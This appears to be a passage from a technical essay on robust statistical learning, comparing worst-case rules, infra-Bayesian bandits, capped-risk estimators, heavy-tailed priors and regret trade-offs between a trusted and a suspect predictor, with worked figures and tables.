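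For example, suppose a quantity can be 0, 1 or 2, and the designer knows only that its mean is 1. The set then ranges from "always 1" to "0 or 2 with equal probability". The distribution with the highest entropy gives each value a probability of 1/3. A learner that predicts this way loses log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, whichever distribution in the set is true. Any other prediction loses more than that on average if the three values are equally likely, so its worst case is higher. But if the quantity is always 1, the cautious learner still loses 1.58 bits, while a learner that knew the value would lose nothing.

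For a single binary outcome, the learner predicts 1/2 if the allowed range includes 1/2, and otherwise predicts the end of the range closest to 1/2. In the three-hypothesis example, the probability of a 1 on day 11 ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the learner would predict 0.76. If Steady is true, its loss is on average 0.09 bits higher than if it had predicted 0.89.

Grünwald and Halpern argue that the rule is less pessimistic than many people think, because few would call a maximum-entropy prediction overly pessimistic. This defence is fair when the set is narrow. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone should use the rule, but warn that the known conflict between maximising entropy and Bayesian updating also applies to the rule.

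### One bit on every disputed round

In the sequence case, once the data have refuted the ordinary hypotheses, the probability of the true outcome can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1. The range includes 1/2, so the learner predicts 1/2 and loses one bit. It does this on every disputed round, where some allowed contaminant fits all the data so far but predicts the other symbol. The loss occurs even if no adversarial hypothesis exists, as long as the designer can't rule one out.

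The mixture does worse on the round of an actual attack, when it can lose its last 3.2 bits at once, but after that it can lose no more. The guarded learner can keep losing, because refuting one contaminant leaves others in the set that fit the data equally well and err on the next round. By the fourth disputed round, it has lost more than the mixture ever could, and every round is disputed if the contaminant can be anything.

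The table shows how the loss depends on the ratio of adversarial to true prior weight, assuming that the true hypothesis predicts with certainty and that all 10,000 rounds are disputed.

| ε/δ | Lowest probability of the true outcome | Prediction for the true outcome | Loss per round | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0014 bits | 14 bits |
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.17 bits | 1,700 bits |
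| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 10,000 bits |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 10,000 bits |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | almost 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 10,000 bits |

At any ratio of 1 or more, the learner does no better than tossing a coin. These totals slightly overstate the loss, because the learner is not cautious from the first round. In the sequence case, it predicts almost normally until it has lost about 17 bits, because before then a contaminant has too little weight to matter.

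The protection is also weak. Suppose a round has a million units at stake, and the learner picks its answer at random according to its stated probability. Under attack, it loses 890,000 units on average if it uses the mixture, and 500,000 if it states a probability of 1/2.

The rule is more useful when the learner has a safe action. Suppose it can decline to act, with a fixed loss of 1,000 units. On the round where an error would lose a million units, declining has by far the smallest worst-case loss, so the learner declines. On an ordinary round, where an error loses 1 unit, it would decline only if the loss from declining were less than half a unit. The loss of accuracy from robustness then depends on how large the loss from the safe action is and how often the learner takes it.

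### Beliefs that widen as data arrive

Dilation occurs when a range of probabilities widens whatever the learner observes, whereas information normally narrows the range. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins, the first fair and the second with an unknown probability p of landing heads. Before either toss, the probability that the coins match is exactly 1/2, because p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for every p. After the first coin is tossed, the probability of a match becomes p if it landed heads and 1 − p if it landed tails, and either value can be anything from 0 to 1.

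Dilation can make a worst-case learner depart from the plan that was best beforehand. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, a learner must predict Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing X, which may be related to Y in any way. Before seeing X, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever X is, which gives an error rate of 1/3. After seeing X, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best worst-case choice is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time. This is predictable in advance, and the learner would do better not to look at X.

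The same conflict is more extreme when the learner predicts sequences. Suppose the learner must commit, before the first round, to a probability for every possible sequence. The distribution with the highest entropy then spreads the contaminant's weight over sequences that the designer's prior had almost excluded. Every sequence keeps at least 1 − ε times its original probability, so this precaution adds at most 0.00001 bits of loss over all 10,000 rounds. But it also hardly changes any prediction, so it gives almost no protection. If the learner instead applies the rule again on each round, it loses up to 10,000 bits with the same set of priors and the same loss function.

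Grünwald and Halpern reply that each answer is right for a different game. In one, an opponent chooses a distribution from the set before the learner observes anything, and the learner does best with the advance plan. In the other, the opponent chooses after seeing the observation, and the learner does best by updating every distribution and then applying the rule. An adversarial hypothesis is in the prior from the start, which fits the first game. But if the hypothesis can predict the data, being fixed before the observation is little disadvantage to it.

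They also give a condition, called rectangularity, under which the conflict disappears. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the observation with other members' probabilities for what follows it. With such a set, the decision that is optimal after updating every member was also optimal in advance. Making a set rectangular requires adding distributions to it. In the example with X and Y, the smallest rectangular set contains every distribution, so the learner becomes consistent by tossing a coin from the beginning.

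Other replies change how the learner updates. Grünwald and Halpern find that it is sometimes best to ignore the observation, though in a version of the Monty Hall puzzle neither ignoring it nor conditioning on it is optimal. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) responds to dilation by studying update rules that narrow the range instead. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* adds levels of belief about the members of the set and argues, partly by conjecture, that the highest levels avoid dilation in effect. A designer can also check for the risk of dilation in advance. According to *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013), dilation can occur only if the set includes a distribution under which the two events are independent, which in the coin example is the distribution with p = 1/2.

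### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism takes the worst case within each hypothesis. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They start from the premise that the world is more complex than any learner inside it, so none of the learner's hypotheses can describe the world exactly. A hypothesis can still correctly describe some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest unspecified.

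A hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in that set. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks this distribution "Murphy". The guaranteed value of a hypothesis is the value of its best action. Suppose the learner earns 1 for each correct guess of a bit. The hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" then guarantees an expected reward of 1 on the rounds it covers and 1/2 on the others, where the learner can guess by tossing a coin.

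*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a computer that controls a city's traffic lights. Residents take a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The hypothesis specifies the average and lets an adversary, Murphy, choose the split. The computer can learn the average from experience and choose light settings that work acceptably for any split.

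Infra-Bayesianism also has its own answer to inconsistency over time. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate it with a fair coin that the learner sees before saying "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

- Copy pays 1 if the learner's word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- Reverse Heads always pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, saying "tails" pays 1 and saying "heads" pays 0.

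Always saying "tails" guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, since it earns 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Matching the coin guarantees only 0.25, its expected reward in Reverse Heads. But if the learner sees heads and simply updates both environments on that, saying "heads" and saying "tails" look equally good, because each earns a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

The learner can fix this by remembering what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the probability of tails, that reward is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Adding these amounts back restores the guarantees of 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads". An infra-Bayesian learner therefore stores an extra number with each distribution, and every update adds to it the expected reward from the outcomes that did not happen.

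This makes the learner follow the plan it would have made in advance. In the sequence case, an infra-Bayesian learner with the contaminated set of priors would avoid the loss of 10,000 bits, but it would have almost no protection against adversarial hypotheses.

### What the regret bounds guarantee

Most of the theory concerns bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the outcome of that choice. Regret here is the number of rounds T times the guaranteed value of the true hypothesis, minus the reward the learner earns. A hypothesis counts as true if the world always stays within its sets.

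*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to episodic reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which state comes next. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) examines which of these problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Work | Problem | Regret grows like | Efficient algorithm |
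|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, on imprecise bandits | Linear bandits | √T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear bandits, with a better dependence on dimension | √T | No |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | H√(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Linear bandits whose arms and outcomes each fill a ball | √T | Yes |

The bound for episodes becomes useful only after many episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, it is about 6.3 units of reward per episode after 10,000 episodes and about 0.6 after a million. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the most an episode can yield is 10.

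In Kosoy and Pathak's problem, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome of an arm must satisfy. A simple version of their learner starts with a narrow guess about which averages are possible. It plays one arm for a block of n rounds, averages the outcomes and widens the guess if the result falls outside it. It then picks the arm with the best worst case under that guess. Longer blocks reduce noise but slow learning, and the best compromise gives regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. A refined version achieves √T, and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

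These bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class and do not depend on prior weights, so a large ε/δ does not weaken them. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a 2024 forum post about the thesis behind the first of these results, Kosoy notes that the bound is worst-case over the class and therefore not really Bayesian. The post describes the work as a test of whether infra-Bayesian learning can work with a reasonable amount of data. It is not yet known whether linear algorithms will have a place in the final theory.

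The bounds limit only the total regret, as the 20-bit bound does for a mixture, so a learner can satisfy them and still fail on one important round. With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, which allows many such failures. The bounds also grow with the range of possible rewards, so a round with a million units at stake raises the limit for the whole sequence.

This notion of regret is also weaker, as Kosoy notes, because it compares the learner with what the true hypothesis guarantees, not with the best arm in hindsight. If the guarantee is poor, a learner can have no regret and still perform badly. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that the learner's average reward eventually matches or exceeds the highest guarantee among them. Including precise hypotheses as well as vague ones therefore partly remedies the problem, by improving performance when the world turns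 out to be orderly. The weaker comparison is also reasonable because, in some of these problems, regret to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies pure prediction in which the learner can name several possible labels at once. A prediction is correct if one of the labels is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is constant or grows like √N or N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

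### Experiments with worst-case learners

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured how much reward it loses by being cautious. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. The world may be safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky and prepares for the worse of the two cases. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

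| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly safe worlds, the cautious, infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The arms differ by 0.4 per round, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The cautious agent learns which arm is better but avoids it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap. In mostly risky worlds, caution helps only if the Bayesian agent's prior is badly wrong. Going by the medians, the infra-Bayesian agent is a better choice than a Bayesian agent with a 1 percent prior if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky.

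Another test by Aryal and colleagues shows that such an agent may fail to learn. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities can change every round. The agent always picks the second arm, whose probability is never below 0.4, even if the first keeps giving rewards more often. The researchers defend this by arguing that an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its reward. An adversarial hypothesis gains trust in the same way, but the argument would also justify ignoring an arm that is simply better. They acknowledge that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

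*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same worst-case rule to decisions such as which treatment to give a patient. The adversary can shift certain input variables, such as a cholesterol reading, by up to a fixed distance, but does not change the prior. The learner picks the decision whose worst outcome within that distance is best, and collects the data most likely to show which decision that is.

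In tests of 5,000 perturbations on synthetic data with three possible decisions, the method had better average and worst-case outcomes than five alternatives. It also changed its decisions less often as data came in than the closest alternative, which looks for the best decision without considering perturbations. That alternative was more accurate when the inputs were not perturbed.

Small allowed distances worked best when the actual perturbations were mild, and intermediate ones worked best when the perturbations were larger. On osteoarthritis data, a very large distance made the method so pessimistic that it performed worse.

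## Capping the worst-case error of a Bayesian estimate

A learner that prepares only for the worst prior in a set can lose a lot of accuracy in ordinary cases. Hodges and Lehmann (1952) proposed a compromise in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*. The designer sets a ceiling on risk, somewhat above the minimax risk. Of the procedures whose risk stays under the ceiling for every parameter value, the designer picks the one with the lowest average risk under the stated prior. Hodges and Lehmann called this a restricted Bayes solution.

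In the estimation case, the minimax risk is 1, which is the risk of reporting X itself. If the designer will accept an additional risk of t, the problem is to

minimise the average risk under N(0,1), subject to risk at θ ≤ 1 + t for every θ.

With t = 0, the only solution is to report X. With no ceiling, the solution is X/2, whose risk has no upper limit.

This compromise is closely related to the Gamma-minimax rule. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, explain that each ceiling corresponds to some contaminated fraction ε, and that the restricted Bayes solution is also the best choice under the worst prior in that epsilon-contamination class. The worst contaminant puts all its weight where the estimator's risk is highest, so the worst average risk in the class is

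(1 − ε) × average risk under the stated prior + ε × highest risk.

### Limiting how far the prior can move an estimate

The estimate X/2 does badly far from zero because it always moves halfway from the observation to the prior mean. If θ is 10, the estimate will be around 5. In 1971 the statisticians Efron and Morris suggested compromises between the Bayes estimate and X that avoid these large errors but still do well if the prior is right. Their "limited translation" rule puts a limit k on how far the prior can move the estimate away from the data:

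- If X is between −2k and 2k, the estimate is X/2.
- If X is above 2k, the estimate is X − k.
- If X is below −2k, the estimate is X + k.

With k = 1, an observation of 1 still gives an estimate of 0.5. An observation of 4 gives 3 instead of 2, and an observation of 10 gives 9 instead of 5.

When θ is very large, the estimate is almost always X − k, which has variance 1 and bias −k, so its risk is 1 + k². Koenker and Gu prove that the estimate's risk is at most 1 + k² for every θ. The table compares the three estimates.

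| True θ | Risk of X/2 | Risk with a limit of 1 | Risk of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.78 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 25.25 | 2.00 | 1 |

Under the stated prior, X/2 has the lowest average risk, and any other estimate's average risk is higher by its average squared distance from X/2. The limited estimate differs from X/2 only when |X| exceeds 2k, and then by |X|/2 − k. X has a variance of 2 under the stated prior, so setting k = 1 changes the estimate for 16 percent of observations, most of them only slightly, and raises the average risk from 0.5 to 0.528.

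### The trade-off curve

The table below repeats the calculation for other limits. The last column gives the rate at which average risk rises per unit of reduction in the highest risk as the designer tightens the limit.

| Limit k | Observations affected | Average risk | Highest risk | Rise in average risk per unit off the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.500 | Unbounded | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5004 | 5.00 | 0.0005 |
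| 1.5 | 3% | 0.504 | 3.25 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.528 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 29% | 0.566 | 1.56 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.640 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 72% | 0.775 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.00 | Unbounded |

Lowering the highest risk from 5 to 2 adds 0.028 to the average risk. Lowering it from 2 to 1.25 adds another 0.11, and the final step from 1.25 to 1 adds 0.36.

A loose limit loses little accuracy because it affects only observations that the prior makes very unlikely, which are also the ones where X/2 can be badly wrong. A tight limit changes the estimate for ordinary observations, where the prior was helping. The highest risk is 1 + k², so lowering k also reduces it less when k is already small. Reducing k from 2 to 1.75 lowers the highest risk by 0.94, while reducing it from 0.25 to 0 lowers it by 0.06.

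The rate in the last column equals ε/(1 − ε), so a designer can use it to choose a limit. A limit of 1 suits a designer who thinks there is about a 5 percent chance that θ came from an unexpected and unfavourable source. If the designer puts that chance at 29 percent, the best limit is about 0.5.

The whole curve becomes less important as data accumulate. With 100 observations, even the strictest limit increases the average risk by only 1 percent.

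### Exact solutions and other priors

The limited translation rule only approximates the restricted Bayes solution, because it solves an easier problem in which contamination can distort the distribution of X directly instead of only the distribution of θ. The exact solution is the posterior mean under the worst contaminated prior. James Berger's 1985 textbook called such rules "usually extremely messy", but Koenker and Gu, who quote it, compute them efficiently with modern optimisation software.

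In their solutions, the worst contaminant puts its weight on separate points, and the weights shrink roughly exponentially toward the tails. The estimator's risk reaches the ceiling exactly at those points. For the normal prior, the exact rule is hardly better than limited translation. At ε = 0.2, both have an average squared error of about 0.60 in simulations, and their highest risks are 1.36 and 1.38.

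The loss of accuracy depends on how informative the prior is. The next table gives Koenker and Gu's simulation results for the exact rule at ε = 0.2, with noise of variance 1.

| Stated prior for θ | Average error without a ceiling | Average error with a ceiling | Highest risk with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| Uniform from −2 to 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
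| Either −2 or 2, equally likely | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.67 |

The ceiling raises average error by about 50 percent under the two-point prior, which is the most informative, and by about 20 percent under the others. A ceiling makes no difference when the ordinary Bayes estimate is already minimax, as it is if θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the prior puts half its weight on each end. The estimate's risk is then at most 0.45.

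Koenker and Gu also test a learner that estimates its prior from many similar problems. At ε = 0.1 with a normal prior, the average error is 0.554 when the learner estimates the prior from 1,000 problems and 0.550 when it knows the prior. With 100 problems, the figures are 0.580 and 0.548. Estimating the prior from so few problems adds almost as much error as the ceiling does.

### When the designer cannot choose a ceiling

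Choosing a ceiling is difficult without some idea of how wrong the prior might be. Economists have developed an alternative that compares an estimator with an oracle, an imagined statistician who knows the limit on the prior's error. In the estimation case, suppose that θ comes from a bell curve of variance 1 whose centre may be up to B away from 0. Let R\*(B) be the lowest worst-case average risk that someone who knows B can achieve. It is 0.5 when B is 0 and approaches 1 as B grows. The estimator's adaptation regret is the ratio

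adaptation regret at B = (estimator's worst-case average risk for that B) / R\*(B),

usually stated as a percentage increase. An optimally adaptive estimator makes the largest adaptation regret over all values of B as small as possible. Unlike the regret in earlier sections, this is a ratio of risks and not a difference in losses.

Reporting X has an adaptation regret of 100 percent at B = 0, because its risk is 1 when 0.5 was achievable. The adaptation regret of X/2 grows without bound as B increases. A limited translation rule with k of about 0.44 is close to optimal and keeps adaptation regret to roughly 35 percent for every B. Its average risk under the stated prior is 0.67 and its highest risk is 1.19. This k is a much tighter limit than k = 1, which can leave the learner with about twice the oracle's risk if the prior's centre is far off.

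The same method can combine a precise estimate that may be biased with a noisier one that isn't. For example, it can estimate how much an additional newspaper raised turnout in US presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. A robust method gives 0.43 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. A method that is reliable only if the effect was the same everywhere gives 0.26, with a standard error of 0.09. The optimally adaptive estimate is 0.36. Its adaptation regret is at most 44 percent, compared with 145 percent for the robust method, but its worst-case risk is 39 percent higher.

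Adaptation works less well when the assumption at issue would make an estimate far more precise. In a simple comparison of American men's earnings, each extra year of schooling appears to raise pay by about 7.1 percent, with a standard error of 0.03 points. This comparison may be biased because more able people may stay in school longer. A method that avoids this bias by using only differences in schooling related to when people were born gives about 10.2 percent, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The optimally adaptive estimate is 7.1 percent, but its worst-case risk is 455 percent higher than that of the unbiased method. Capping that increase at 50 percent moves the estimate to 8.0 percent and raises the largest adaptation regret from 493 percent to more than 15,000 percent. Someone who suspects a large bias would still reasonably prefer the cap.

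### Estimating many quantities together

With three or more unknown means, a learner can use prior guesses without raising its worst-case total risk. The James–Stein estimator moves every observation toward its guess by the same proportion, and the data determine the proportion. Efron and Morris (1975) give a bound on its total risk for p means with noise of variance 1:

total risk ≤ p − (p − 2)² / (p − 2 + D),

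where D is the sum of the squared distances between the true means and the guesses. Reporting the data has a total risk of p, so the James–Stein estimator does better however wrong the guesses are. If every guess is exactly right, its total risk is only 2.

Some estimators improve on James–Stein while keeping the same worst-case guarantee. Hansen (2015), in *Shrinkage Efficiency Bounds*, calculates the lowest risk that a broad class of these estimators could achieve at each set of true means, then measures how far an estimator's risk can exceed it. For three means, the largest excess is 1.11 for James–Stein and 0.31 for a simple rule that Hansen proposes. No estimator in the class can reduce the largest excess below about 0.30.

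However, a guarantee about total risk does not protect individual estimates. Suppose that 99 of 100 means equal their guesses and the last is 10 away. The James–Stein estimator moves the last observation about halfway to its guess, which raises the risk of that estimate from 1 to about 25, even though the total risk is still about half that of the raw data. An adversary who cares about a particular estimate could exploit this. Efron and Morris therefore suggested compromises between James–Stein and the raw data.

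In a well-known example from baseball, Efron and Morris predicted the batting averages of 18 players for the rest of the 1970 season by moving each player's early average about 80 percent of the way toward the group average. Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, 0.400 over his first 45 at-bats. The method predicted 0.290 for him, but he hit 0.346 over the rest of the season.

### Heavy-tailed priors

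A designer can get a similar result without an explicit limit by choosing a prior that gives extreme values more probability. Under a normal prior, a very large θ is almost impossible because the density falls so fast in the tails. The density of a double exponential prior falls more slowly. If this prior has the same quartiles as N(0,1), it moves the estimate by at most about 1.03, so it works much like a limited translation rule with k = 1.

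A Cauchy prior has still heavier tails. Its pull toward the center of the prior grows at first, then shrinks as the observation moves further away. For an observation of 10, a Cauchy prior with the same quartiles as the normal prior shifts the estimate by about 0.2, compared with 5 for the normal prior. Far from the center, the risk returns to nearly 1.

Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, applied these priors to the 1970 data.

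| Method | Prediction for Clemente | Mean squared error over 18 players (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over first 45 at-bats | 0.400 | 4.18 |
| Group average for everyone | 0.265 | 1.35 |
| Normal prior | 0.290 | 1.20 |
| Double exponential prior | 0.304 | 1.19 |
| Cauchy prior | 0.314 | 1.14 |

Here the guard improved average accuracy as well as the prediction for Clemente. But 18 players in one season are weak evidence that this happens in general, and if the normal prior is exactly right, no other prior can do better on average. The heavier tails also made some predictions worse. Munson, for example, hit 0.178 at first and 0.316 afterwards, and the prediction was 0.245 with the normal prior and 0.238 with the Cauchy prior.

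Pericchi and Pérez found that models with normal priors scored slightly better on two standard measures for choosing between models, even though those models' 80 percent prediction intervals missed Clemente's result. A designer who relied on such measures could reject an effective safeguard.

They also show that choosing a heavier tail can be equivalent to caring more about errors in extreme cases. Suppose the designer keeps the normal prior but multiplies the squared error by a weight w(θ). The best estimate is then

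average of w(θ) × θ under the posterior / average of w(θ) under the posterior.

If w(θ) is the Cauchy density divided by the normal density, this estimate equals the ordinary posterior mean under the Cauchy prior. A designer can therefore justify a heavy-tailed prior by the harm errors would do at extreme values, without believing those values are common.

### When the adversary imitates the truth

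These guards work when the data conflict with the prior. An observation of 10 is surprising under a prior centred on 0, so the guard relies more on the data. In the sequence case, there is no such conflict before the attack, because the adversarial hypotheses have matched every observation.

The guards also need a safe estimate to fall back on. In the estimation case, that estimate is X. In the sequence case, past symbols alone do not determine a prediction for the next one, so the only fallback is the coin-toss prediction of 1/2.

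A ceiling on risk can make an attack more effective. If the ceiling covers every hypothesis, the learner must keep its expected loss within it even when an adversarial hypothesis is true. In the three-hypothesis example, the mixture assigns probability 0.76 to a 1 on day 11. If Turncoat were true, the expected log loss of that prediction would be 1.89 bits. A ceiling of 1.5 bits would lower the probability to 0.67, which would raise the learner's expected loss from 0.56 to 0.68 bits if Steady is true.

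The learner can also cap its loss on each round by giving every outcome at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1/10,000, it can never lose more than 13.3 bits on a round. If the true hypothesis predicts every symbol with certainty, this minimum adds only about 1.4 bits to the total loss over 10,000 rounds. But the attack in the sequence case causes a loss of only 3.2 bits, so the cap would not reduce it. That would require a minimum above 1/9, which would add at least 1,700 bits over the same 10,000 rounds.

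If ε/δ were 2¹⁰⁰, the low minimum would help more, reducing the loss on the attacked round from 100 bits to 13.3. But the learner would still give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9999 and would almost certainly act on it.

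## Guaranteeing low regret to a trusted predictor

A designer may have an older, weaker predictor with a good safety record and a stronger one that could contain adversarial hypotheses. A learner can combine the two so that its total loss never exceeds the trusted predictor's by more than a chosen amount, and rely on the suspect predictor as far as that limit allows. The limit may make the learner fall further behind the suspect predictor when that predictor is better. For two predictors and absolute loss, an exact formula gives how much further.

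### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case loss

Minimising the worst-case loss, as the Gamma-minimax rule does over a set of priors, does not guarantee low regret to a trusted predictor. Suppose the outcomes could be any sequence of 10,000 binary symbols. A learner that guesses by tossing a fair coin each round makes 5,000 errors on average whatever the sequence, and no learner has a better worst case. The rule therefore allows the learner to toss a coin in every round, even if one of its two predictors is always right.

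Minimax regret avoids this. A strategy's regret on a sequence is its shortfall against whichever predictor did better on that sequence, and minimax regret picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Tossing a coin has a regret of 5,000 on any sequence that one predictor gets entirely right, whereas the best strategy has a regret of at most about 40 on every sequence. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

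The same problem arises when doctors use a randomised trial to choose a treatment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the worst-case rule ignores the trial data, and that the statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), the rule typically results in keeping the existing treatment. In a balanced trial, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the best average result.

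Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that minimax regret can make the choice between two options depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. *Econometrics For Decision Making* replies that this never leads to choosing an option that is worse than another in every circumstance. The objection still matters to a designer, because adding a predictor to the comparison list can change how the learner treats the others.

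### The exact trade-off for two predictors

Koolen worked out every pair of regret bounds that a learner can guarantee over T rounds. When T is large, the best pairs are

bound against the trusted predictor = f(−u)√T,

bound against the suspect predictor = f(u)√T,

where f(u) = u·erf(√2·u) + e^(−2u²)/√(2π) + u.

For positive u, erf(√2·u) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within 2u of zero. The designer chooses u, and a larger u favours the trusted predictor more. The derivation uses one predictor that always answers 0 and another that always answers 1, but Koolen proves that the same trade-off holds for any two predictors whose loss on each round is between 0 and 1.

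The table gives the bounds for 10,000 rounds, in extra errors on average for a learner that answers at random with its stated probability.

| u | Bound against the trusted predictor | Bound against the suspect predictor | Starting weight on the suspect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 108 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 201 | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 300 | 0.1% |

Lowering the first bound from 40 to less than one error raises the second by 161, or 1.6 percent of rounds. Suppose the trusted predictor errs on 1,000 rounds and the suspect predictor on 300. With u = 1, the learner makes at most 501 errors, which is at least 499 fewer than the trusted predictor, while the suspect predictor makes 700 fewer. With u = 0, the learner makes at most 340 errors. But if the suspect predictor errs on 900 rounds, the learner with u = 1 is not guaranteed to make fewer errors than the trusted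 predictor.

No learner can guarantee a regret below 40 to both predictors. To see why, suppose fair coin tosses determine the outcomes. Every learner then makes 5,000 errors on average, while the better of two predictors that always disagree makes only about 4,960. The learner's average regret to the better predictor is therefore 40, so some sequence must produce a regret of at least 40. Andoni and Panigrahy (2013), in *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs*, trace the result to work by Thomas Cover in 1965.

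The best strategy also uses coin tosses. With u = 1, the learner gives the suspect predictor a weight in each round equal to its probability of finishing more than 200 errors ahead if coin tosses decided all the remaining rounds. The suspect predictor therefore needs a larger lead to gain the learner's trust early on than near the end.

The predictors' relative standing changes only on rounds where they disagree. If the designer knows that they will disagree on at most 400 rounds, √T is 20 rather than 100, and the bounds with u = 1 fall to 0.17 and 40. The guard is therefore less of a burden when the trusted predictor is nearly as good as the suspect one.

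The strategy requires the designer to know T. Andoni and Panigrahy solve a version with no fixed end, in which older rounds gradually count for less. When the learner's memory is equivalent to 10,000 rounds, the best balanced bound is about 46 errors.

### What a prior can do

Under log loss, the prior determines the trade-off between regret to the trusted predictor and regret to the suspect one. If the trusted predictor has a prior weight of 0.9 and the suspect one has 0.1, the mixture's total regret is at most 0.15 bits to the first and 3.3 bits to the second, for any number of rounds. These bounds require the learner to update the weights after each round. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that if the learner instead averaged the predictions with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound of 0.15 bits in total would become 0.15 bits per round.

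No other method can improve on these bounds in general. Suppose the two predictors are certain of different sequences. To keep its regret to r₁ bits against one and r₂ bits against the other, a learner must give their sequences probabilities of at least 2^(−r₁) and 2^(−r₂). These probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, and a prior of 0.9 and 0.1 already sums to 1. Koolen states that in certain log loss games, every best trade-off between regrets corresponds to exactly one prior.

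In the sequence case, the designer could add a trusted predictor to the mixture with a weight of 1/2. The bound on regret to the truth would rise from 20 bits to 21, and the learner's total loss would never exceed the trusted predictor's by more than one bit.

Absolute loss does not allow such constant bounds because, unlike log loss, it is not "mixable". *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) explains that constant regret is possible only for mixable losses, for which a learner can blend several predictions into one without losing too much on any outcome.

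The standard method for absolute loss is Hedge, which gives each predictor a weight proportional to

prior weight × e^(−γ × total loss so far).

This is Bayes' rule if γ is 1 and the loss is log loss measured with natural logarithms. For other losses, a smaller γ makes the learner respond more slowly to the record. A bound in *Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026) implies that if losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret to a predictor with prior weight w is at most

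ln(1/w)/γ + γT/2.

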